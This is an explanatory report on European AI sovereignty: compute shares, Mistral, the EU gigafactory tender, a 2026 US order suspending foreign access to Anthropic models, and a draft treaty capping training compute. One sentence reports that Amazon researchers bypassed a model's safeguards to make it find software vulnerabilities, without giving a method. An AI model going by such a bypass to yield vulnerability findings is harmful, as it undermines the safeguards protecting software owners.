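# European digital sovereignty and an American-led halt to frontier AI

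## Europe's position in frontier AI

European digital sovereignty is the aim of Europe deciding for itself who supplies, runs and governs the digital technology it relies on. In artificial intelligence (AI), it has come to mean having European companies that can build advanced models, large computing sites in Europe, and less dependence on the United States. Separately, some researchers, politicians and companies want to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems because these systems may become dangerous. A halt is a binding stop to development beyond a set limit. No government had imposed one by December 2026, though American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026.

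European digital sovereignty and an American-led halt to frontier AI may conflict. American companies lead the field, so a halt might preserve their lead and leave the European Union (EU) with whatever it had built when the halt began. It might also give others time to catch up. Much of that argument depends on how far behind Europe is and how quickly it is building.

### Models, chips and what they cost

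Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model is a single system that can draft a contract, translate it, write software and work through a mathematical problem. A model that led the field two years ago may be mediocre now.

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output is good. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model for users, and every question someone asks a chatbot uses a little chip time. Compute is the computing power used for both training and inference. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a newer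 chip counts as more than one.

Inference costs rise with the number of users, wherever those users are. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training costs don't depend on the number of users, so a developer in a country of five million people must spend as much to train a leading model as one in a country of three hundred million. The paper projected that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These are extrapolations, and cheaper methods could make the actual costs lower. The paper reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral got close to frontier performance for less money.

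The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and modify it on their own machines. Users of a closed model reach it through the developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off. Open-weight models therefore appeal to anyone worried about dependence, but they lag behind closed ones. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for certain capabilities and more than six months overall. They also expected security agencies to press developers not to publish the strongest models, which would widen the gap.

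### Europe's share of the world's compute

The same group estimated that the United States controlled about 75 percent of global AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives nearly the same shares for 2025, around 75 percent for the United States and less than 5 percent for the EU. The estimates may match partly because they share data, since Abecassis and colleagues take their shares from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI computing sites. For October 2025, they counted 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, three of which (Britain, Canada and Japan) are outside the EU.

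Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than the single cluster Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. France has plans on the scale of a gigawatt of electrical power, but they judge that these will at best match what the leaders built years earlier. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

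Delays hold Europe back more than expensive electricity or a shortage of subsidies, the usual explanations for its lag, according to Carnegie's financial modelling of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A year's delay costs an American site of that size about $550 million over its life, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices. Projects take longer in Europe, though not everywhere. Carnegie estimates that getting from project approval to running chips typically takes 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, where the grid is among the most congested in Europe. Finland would overtake the United States in the model if American projects slipped by a year.

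The paper describes these estimates as highly uncertain and treats the ranking of countries as more reliable than the number of months. The estimates also leave out early planning and land permits, so the actual waits are longer. But if the model is roughly right, a good part of Europe's deficit comes from delays in grid connection and permitting, which governments can reduce without outspending American companies.

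Europe is less badly off in research talent. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the strength of countries outside the two leaders, because it includes people such as a Greek researcher employed in California. It shows whom Europe might recruit but gives little indication of who works there today.

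### Mistral

When European politicians speak of a home-grown AI champion, they usually mean Mistral AI. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the company in Paris in 2023, after working for Google DeepMind and Meta. Mensch, its chief executive, said that year that he wanted to create a European champion with a global mission and an open approach to the technology, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*. He has also said that the company exists to be the most capital-efficient in AI, which was a necessity because it had far less money than its American rivals. In September 2025 a funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, which is large for a European start-up but small compared with the American spending described above. Three months earlier, Mistral and Nvidia had announced a European computing service that would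 start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

Mistral designs its models to save computation. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, divided into 128 blocks, or "experts", but it uses only four experts for each fragment of text. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*, about 6 billion parameters, or one in twenty, are active at a time, which makes inference cheaper. The company presents the model as part of its commitment to open-source AI, although Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, is closed. When it announced Mistral Small 4, the company also joined a development coalition around Nvidia's Nemotron models, so it has American partners as well as American chips.

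Mistral Medium 3 also provides the clearest measure of how far the company trails the frontier. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Mistral Medium 3* puts the model at 133. An Anthropic model from October 2024 has the same score, so Mistral was at least six months behind when it released Medium 3 in May 2025, and 24 models already ranked higher. Open-weight models that Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba had published a few weeks earlier both scored 132. The best score has since risen to 173, but most of that 40-point gap comes from progress at the frontier since Medium 3's release, so it does not measure Mistral's current lag.

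Mistral's current flagship is Mistral Large 4 (ML4), which the company announced in October 2026. It scores 26 on the intelligence index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, whose page *Mistral* lists this as the highest score of any Mistral model. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) reports that Mistral bills ML4 as the strongest open-weight AI outside China. If the claim holds up, it is a real achievement, since Meta and other American firms also publish open-weight models. But Mistral is also conceding that the best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of ML4, and those models trail the closed American ones.

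### The AI gigafactories

The EU's main answer to the shortage of compute is a plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large sites for training and running advanced models. Private companies will build them with some public funding. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and run shared supercomputers, is in charge of choosing the gigafactories.

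To qualify as an AI gigafactory, a site must have three to four times the computing capacity of the best of Europe's 19 existing "AI factories", which are smaller publicly funded centres. The benchmark is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides the competition into two lots and the growth of each site into two phases.

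| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

Together, the seven sites would start with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to at least 600,000. The larger figure is a multiple of Europe's current capacity and a little over half of what the United States had in October 2025 on the count above. Each site would cost at least €4–5 billion by the official estimate, while the leading cluster of 2028 is projected to cost $20.6 billion. The plan may also have become less ambitious since 2025, when EuroHPC JU was describing sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. The medium sites now fall short of that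 number, and because the tender measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a 2022 chip, a bidder who installs newer chips can meet the minimum with far fewer of them.

The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for its construction. They agree on a price over a period such as five years, and the operators use that promise to borrow the money to build. The EU may contribute up to 17 percent of what a site spends on computing equipment, and member states must at least match its contribution. Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputing, calculates the basic split as 17 percent from the EU, 17 percent from the states and 66 percent from the companies, which also pay all the running costs. A large site can therefore receive its full €1 billion from the EU only if it buys nearly €6 billion worth of equipment.

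The Commission expects the whole gigafactory programme to draw €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from investors. The €30 billion total is about a twentieth of what the big American companies are spending this year, and Europe would spread it over several years. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted at the launch that only about €1 billion was committed. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which the member states are still negotiating.

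EuroHPC JU will judge the bids with outside experts, and its Governing Board will rank them and offer contracts from the top of the list down until the money runs out. The lead company in each bid must be controlled by EU states or citizens, but the customers need not be. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique from a European think tank, points to a clause that lets global cloud companies serve as anchor customers, with services that may fall outside the sites' sovereignty conditions. The clause is there because European demand alone may not fill the machines at first. The chips will also be largely American. After the EU's trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.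 Bidders may propose to phase in European designs later if they think those are ready.

The EU's tender for AI gigafactories has been delayed repeatedly. Investors seemed eager in June 2025, when the European Commission reported 76 non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries in *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). That same month OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running an estimated 100,000 of them, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The European tender had not yet opened. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave February 2026 as the earliest opening date, but the tender opened on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. On 22 October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa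 amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Two weeks later EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their national budget procedures and commit their share. The deadline for the large sites remained 3 December and has now passed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, wrote on 13 November that the programme had yet to take off properly, and blamed the fight between member states over competitiveness spending in the next budget. The lack of bids is weaker evidence of a stall than it looks, because most consortia are still writing three weeks before a deadline. At least one group is serious about bidding. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced on 16 November that they would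 bid for a gigafactory spread over Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site yet to be chosen. The public money is stuck, first the national shares and then the expansion phase.

Even on the original schedule, the first and smaller phase would not have started until the second half of 2028. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) scheduled selection for early 2027 and a start within 18 months. With bids for medium sites arriving only in February, those sites will probably start even later. Abecassis and colleagues argued in November 2025 that Europe and its partners could reach the frontier together, but part of their argument no longer holds as written because it relied on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.

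### The technology sovereignty package and who decides

Gigafactories are one programme within a wider policy. The Commission estimates that the EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In response, it presented a technology sovereignty package in June 2026. The most important part for AI is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

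Tripling Europe's data centre capacity means growth of 17 to 25 percent a year, and Europe's share of the world total would rise only if capacity elsewhere grew more slowly. The target covers data centres of every kind, not AI chips in particular. Capacity in Europe is also not necessarily under European control. According to the Commission's impact assessment for the act, cited by Open Future, European operators often lease their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because a contract with one of those three pays back the investment soonest.

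No EU institution can carry out such plans alone. The Commission proposes laws, manages programmes and, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Most laws, including the Cloud and AI Development Act, need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. The heads of government, who held their first AI summit in Dublin in November 2026, set the general direction but pass no laws. The long-term budget needs the consent of Parliament and the agreement of all 27 governments, so a dispute among governments can delay €4 billion for gigafactories.

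Under the EU treaties, member states keep control of national security, defence and their choice of energy sources. They also control most of the permits that determine how fast a data centre can be built. In the gigafactory programme, each government decides how much of its own money to commit. Eighteen had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the tender opened, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland. Nine had not, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria. An international agreement to restrain frontier AI would involve both EU and national powers, because the EU sets the rules for selling AI models in the single market and member states are responsible for national security.

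## What digital sovereignty asks for

European politicians and executives who call for digital sovereignty in AI may want any of four things. One is assured access, so that a hospital or a bank can count on having a good model next year. Another is control, meaning that the hospital or bank can inspect the model, modify it and run it on machines it chooses. Some want Europe to be able to build frontier models itself. And some mainly want the income from AI to stay in Europe, as wages, profits and taxes.

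Europe could have any one of these without the others. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Stanciuc 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). These models are closed, so the agency depends on the three American companies to keep them running. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has control over the models it uses, although it did not build them. It runs Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access or a licence.

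Building AI models and earning income from AI can also happen in different places. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London, but an American company owns it and decides who may use its models. Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, runs entirely on models it buys from American developers. In September 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $8.5 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*.

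A government that funds "sovereignty" therefore has to decide which of these it is paying for. Subsidising data centres adds little control if American cloud companies rent the space, and requiring public bodies to buy European software does not give Europe a frontier model.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the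 company's own foreign employees.

The Commerce Department issued the letter under export controls, the laws that let Washington keep sensitive technology from foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Earlier American controls had targeted chips and servers, mainly those bound for China, according to the trade publication ActuIA. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

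The US government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. European governments had no part in the decision or the argument about it, although their citizens were among those the order named.

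The Commission responded that Sunday. Foo and Bayer (2026), in *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, quote its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also said the order further illustrated why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission was asking both for equal treatment by Washington, which would give Europe access, and for technological sovereignty, which would make Europe depend less on how Washington treats it.

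The request for equal treatment had little success while the order lasted. Brussels held talks with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had lost access to Fable 5. It is less clear whether ENISA lost access to Mythos, because The Next Web lists it among the organisations cut off but also writes that Anthropic had only been in talks to give it access.

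Americans got their access back first. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Reports put the suspension at 18 to 20 days, mostly because they count differently. The order stood for 18 days, and Fable 5 returned 19 days after the cut-off, or 20 days counting both the first and last. Some European users of Mythos 5 may have waited longer, since on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

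The order ended on terms that Anthropic and Washington agreed between themselves. Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to new models before release, faster reports of misuse and staff for joint research. The Commerce Department reserved the right to impose licences again if the company fell short or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A European customer who switched from one American supplier to another would therefore have reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

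### What would have protected a hospital or a bank

The immediate damage to an ordinary European user was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, which is not long enough for a hospital to approve a new model. A bank in Milan could have gone back to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Greenberg Traurig warns about software that switches to the newest model automatically, and companies using such software may have had disruptions that weekend. People were alarmed by how much further the same power could reach. Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers, and an order covering all of its models would have affected every foreign customer.

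A better contract with Anthropic would not have protected the bank from such an order, because the company had to obey its government. A promise from Washington might have helped, though Britain's experience suggests that an ally can expect little when it has to ask after the event. The cheapest protection would have been a second model, already tested on the bank's work and preferably from a supplier outside American jurisdiction. Few had one, and Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously.

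The bank would have been completely protected for any model it controlled. A letter to a company in San Francisco could not have stopped an open-weight model running on the bank's own machines. Renting an American service from a data centre in Europe does not give this protection, although suppliers often sell it as sovereignty. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, concludes that hosting data and compute in France would not prevent a cut-off of American services. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can also compel American providers to hand over data from servers abroad, as Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) explains.

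A European frontier developer would have helped only the organisations that already used its models or could switch to them quickly. Many would have been using Fable 5 anyway if it was better than the European models. Keeping income in Europe would have protected nobody. Legora is a European success by that measure, but an order covering all American models would have left its product with no model to run on.

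Cyber defence is the exception, and the case for building models is strongest there. A hospital that summarises patient letters can manage for a month with last year's model, but an agency trying to find flaws in a power company's software before an attacker does wants the best model available, and a weaker one under its own control is a poor replacement. The French council's reason for saying Europe should not abandon model development to focus only on applications is the loss of access to cybersecurity models such as Mythos.

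### American chips and Chinese models

Most of Europe's options are less clear-cut than a closed American service. The table compares that service with a Mistral open-weight model, which depends on American chips, and with a Chinese open-weight model on European servers.

| | Access | Control | Building | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | Lasts as long as the developer and Washington allow | Very little | None | Model fees leave Europe |
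| Mistral open-weight model | Secure, but to a weaker model | Can run and modify it; training data secret | Yes, with American chips | Mostly stays, apart from the chips |
| Chinese open-weight model on European servers | Secure for the version already downloaded | Can run and modify it; training data secret | None | Server fees stay, apart from the chips |

Mistral's dependence on Nvidia seems to leave it with a similar weakness, since Washington could stop the sale of chips as it stopped access to Fable 5. Mistral is increasing its exposure. A joint venture of Mistral, Nvidia, the French investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX plans an €8.5 billion AI campus near Paris, due to reach 1.4 gigawatts in 2030, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*.

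A ban on chips would act more slowly than the withdrawal of a closed model, which customers lose within minutes of the supplier switching it off. If Nvidia stopped shipping to Europe tomorrow, the chips already in French data centres would keep working, and Mistral could train and sell models for some years while it fell further behind. That would leave time for Mistral to find other suppliers or for governments to negotiate. Nobody is completely independent. Brookings points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips and needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. It seems more useful to ask how long a European user or developer could carry on after a foreign supplier stopped.

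Mistral's models are also harder to inspect than its reputation for openness suggests. It publishes the parameters of its open models but not their training data (Fortune, 2025). Without that data, it's much harder to find out why a model behaves as it does or what material went into it. Almost no developer of open-weight models publishes its training data, so Chinese models have the same gap.

Adopting Chinese models can increase Europe's control over the AI it uses but weaken its ability to build its own, and the word "sovereignty" covers both. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 a Mistral customer switched to the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which it runs on European servers, and halved its costs. Stanciuc, citing Politico, also reports that a large German technology company dropped Mistral for Chinese open models, which may be the same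 case. The customer gained a cheaper system that neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off, but Mistral lost revenue that it needs to train its next model.

Price is likely to decide many such cases. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, 46 percent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. But 43 percent said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they chose where to run it.

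However, European users can count on keeping only the version of a model they have downloaded. Chinese developers decide whether to publish the next one and under what licence. If they stop publishing, European users will fall behind as everyone else moves to newer models. European users also need to know what they have downloaded. The Joint Research Centre is studying the abilities, shortcomings and risks of Chinese models alongside those of American and European models, and the Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work.

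### Building or adopting

In her State of the Union speech in September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe need not build frontier models to draw value from them. Later that month Max Junestrand, Legora's chief executive, called a European frontier lab wishful thinking. He said Europe should build on the models it receives, because it has a chance to lead the world in applications. *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he described software sovereignty as "kind of an excuse" for companies not bold enough to compete globally.

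Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his main argument, that the owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may do with it and which versions stay available, so a continent that owns no frontier model accepts other people's terms. Europe made the same choice over the internet, he wrote, and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He thinks dependence is more dangerous with AI. Huxiu explains that the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, whereas a large model has an owner who can raise the price or withdraw it. A few days later Mensch said that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building.

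Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees with Mensch and is more specific about the money. Software companies now use some of the money they once spent on engineers' salaries to pay for AI models. An engineer in Cologne pays rent and taxes there, but if the company buys an American model instead, that part of its budget goes to the United States.

All three executives have a stake in the answer. Mistral plans to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, so it needs investors and governments to believe that Europe must build its own AI. DeepL wants Europe to have its own models and sells translation software built on AI. Legora buys the models it uses, and as Stanciuc observes, any euro that Europe doesn't spend on a frontier lab is available for companies like Legora. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence, though any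 of them may be right.

The economic disagreement is largely about how much of the value the model's supplier can take. Suppose a European company sells legal software for €100 and pays €20 for the American model it uses. Europe keeps €80, and Junestrand's strategy looks sensible, because Europe would have to spend billions training a rival model to win back the €20. If the supplier can raise its price to €60, Europe keeps €40 and Mensch looks right. The supplier's power to raise its price depends on how many good substitutes there are. Chinese open-weight models now help to keep prices down, as the customer who halved its costs discovered, and this favours the adopters. That could change quickly if the best models stayed closed and only two or three companies made them.

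This sum leaves out the gain to the law firm that buys the software. If its lawyers do in an hour what used to take a day, that gain could be far larger than €100, and it stays in Europe whoever made the model. This is the stronger part of the case for adoption, and there is plenty of room for more, since only 20 percent of EU companies used AI in 2025 by Huxiu's figure. The consultant Jo Caudron argues more broadly, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, that Europe should stop racing to build the most powerful model and compete on using AI well, for which the most useful models are enough.

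One weakness of adoption is that European customers have repeatedly waited longer than American ones for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, because American firms and cybersecurity authorities got them first. When Politico asked Junestrand whether the delay was a competitive disadvantage, he said that of course it was. An American rival to Legora that gets a better model a month earlier can offer a better product for that month, and again after the next release. So the strategy of leading the world in applications needs assured access, which Europe lacked in June.

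Mensch has another argument that seems stronger to me than the one about money, namely that

Europe could not easily reverse a decision to stop training frontier models. Researchers learn to train them by working in the few places that do it, and new companies tend to form near those places. The French council reports that developers in France have very few chances to work at the frontier outside Mistral and AMI Labs. If those developers leave, even a later government with more money would find it hard to start again. This is a reason to keep at least one capable lab in Europe, even if it never leads, but it doesn't show that Europe must match American spending.

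Some people who fear losing the newest American models want Europe to offer large American cloud companies energy and permitting incentives in return for access. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects above all to the suggestion that Europe should accept almost any terms. The aims of digital sovereignty can conflict here, because Europe might secure access by giving up electricity and land that its own developers need.

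Warner and Brookings both favour something between building everything and buying everything. Warner describes sovereignty as a continuum and wants control over the most important points in the supply chain. Brookings recommends that Europe control the layers where it has an advantage and cooperate with countries such as Japan, Korea and Canada on the rest. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether frontier models are among the layers Europe should control, a question on which Mensch and Junestrand disagree.

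### The money, the deadlines and the company pact

Mensch's €260 billion exceeds the EU's annual budget, as Huxiu notes, and is almost nine times the planned cost of the entire gigafactory programme. But it covers cloud services and software of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. A European company that switched to Mistral would still pay for its American office software and database.

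The €260 billion is also a gross figure, since American suppliers spend part of it on European staff and data centres, and their customers get something useful for their money. It is therefore best taken as a warning about what AI bills could become if Europe repeats its experience with cloud computing. The figure supports the aim of keeping income in Europe. But a country with a trade surplus in software can still lose access to a model overnight, so the figure is little help in deciding how to secure access.

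Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the two countries. That puts the deadline between November 2027 and May 2028. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* reports that Mensch said in May 2026 that the next 24 months would be decisive, a period that also ends in May 2028.

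Europe can't match American models within 18 months, since even the first gigafactories will start later than that. The envoy called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. The first two could help factories and hospitals adopt AI, and 18 months is at least a possible deadline for that.

On 2 December eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, pledged to speed up AI development in Europe. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. That figure is an upper limit on possible benefits, not promised investment, so we can't conclude from it that the pact would win back more than half of the €260 billion.

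The pact is interesting mainly because it connects Mistral with the kind of customers it needs. Mistral cannot finance ever larger models if German companies leave it for cheaper Chinese models, and Airbus and BMW could give it steady business. The French council had asked for this in June, when it complained that Europe was doing more to increase the supply of AI than the demand for it. Brookings had warned a year earlier that industrial companies would have to back their declarations with real money, and that some might use the language of sovereignty to obtain subsidies. Orders from the eight companies over the next year will be a better test of the pact than the €150 billion.

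### Which aims a halt would touch

A halt would directly affect only one of the four aims, the ability to build frontier models. Existing permitted uses would continue. The June order did nearly the reverse, stopping foreigners from using two finished models while leaving Anthropic free to train the next one.

Under a halt, the bank in Milan could therefore keep using its current model, whether it rented an American one or ran an open-weight one itself. Like its American competitors, it would miss out on the better model it might have bought the following year. It could also keep modifying an open-weight model, unless the rules counted the extra training as new development. Access to a rented model would still depend on the supplier and its government, because a halt on development would not oblige them to keep selling. The owners of the models in use would still receive the income, and prices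 might rise or fall depending on how many competitors were left.

The limit would affect Mistral most directly. Mistral would have room to grow if the limit were well above its largest training run, but a lower limit could stop its next model.

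## What a halt or a slowdown would forbid

A limit on frontier AI might apply to the size of training runs, to research or to the speed of progress, and Mistral could still do different things under each. A training cap limits the total compute used to train one model, measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that the chips perform over the whole run. Under a cap alone, Mistral could train as many models as it liked below the limit and look for methods that get a better model out of the same number of operations.

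A research ban would forbid work on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. A researcher could break it by testing a good idea on a few chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as reading X-rays, would normally stay legal.

A lasting halt needs both rules, because models improve through better methods as well as larger training runs.

Pacing lets models become more capable, but more slowly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. A developer under such a rule can still train its next model after a waiting period or a safety test. A hospital in Lyon would get next year's model late, whereas under a halt it would keep using this year's.

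### A treaty to stop at 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has published a halt in the form of a full treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses, and the limits on training are these:

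| Total compute of the run | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The cap is lower than what developers had already reached. Training the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low to leave a margin, since the same compute produces a more capable model each year. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what the great powers already had, forcing navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

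Developers could still run and sell every AI model that predates the treaty, however large. This exemption favours whoever has the best models on the day the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for it, which is that many of these models are open-weight and no government could recall all the copies.

The bank in Milan could also keep adapting its open-weight model. The draft treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as further training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for each active parameter and each fragment of text. The bank could therefore train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 17 billion fragments without approval, or about 170 billion with it. That should be more than enough to teach the model the bank's own documents, but it would not turn an old model into a frontier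 one.

By the same rule, a model with 6 billion active parameters, like Mistral Small 4, would reach the cap for new models after training on about 28 trillion fragments. Mistral might therefore still be able to train small, economical models, but it could not train a new flagship on the scale of 2024's DeepSeek-V3.

Even for permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body its training code, supervised access to all its training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site and check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both countries would have to give written permission. Mistral doesn't share its training data even with users of its open models, but under the treaty it would have to show the data to international inspectors before training a medium-sized model in France.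 The technical body could grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considered safe, including for some runs above the cap.

### Sixteen chips

Inspectors can't check what chips are doing unless they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues calculate that a hidden cluster of 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10^24.

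On the same assumptions, the smallest planned European gigafactory, with 25,000 H100-equivalents, would reach the cap in about 11 hours. It could spend the rest of the year on inference and on smaller runs that the inspectors had approved. The EU plans much more than that for these sites.

Countries would have 120 days to find their clusters, register them and move the small ones into larger sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The definition of a cluster covers every supercomputer, including JUPITER. Inspectors could watch the sites in person, by camera or by measuring their power use. If they couldn't tell whether a site was doing forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

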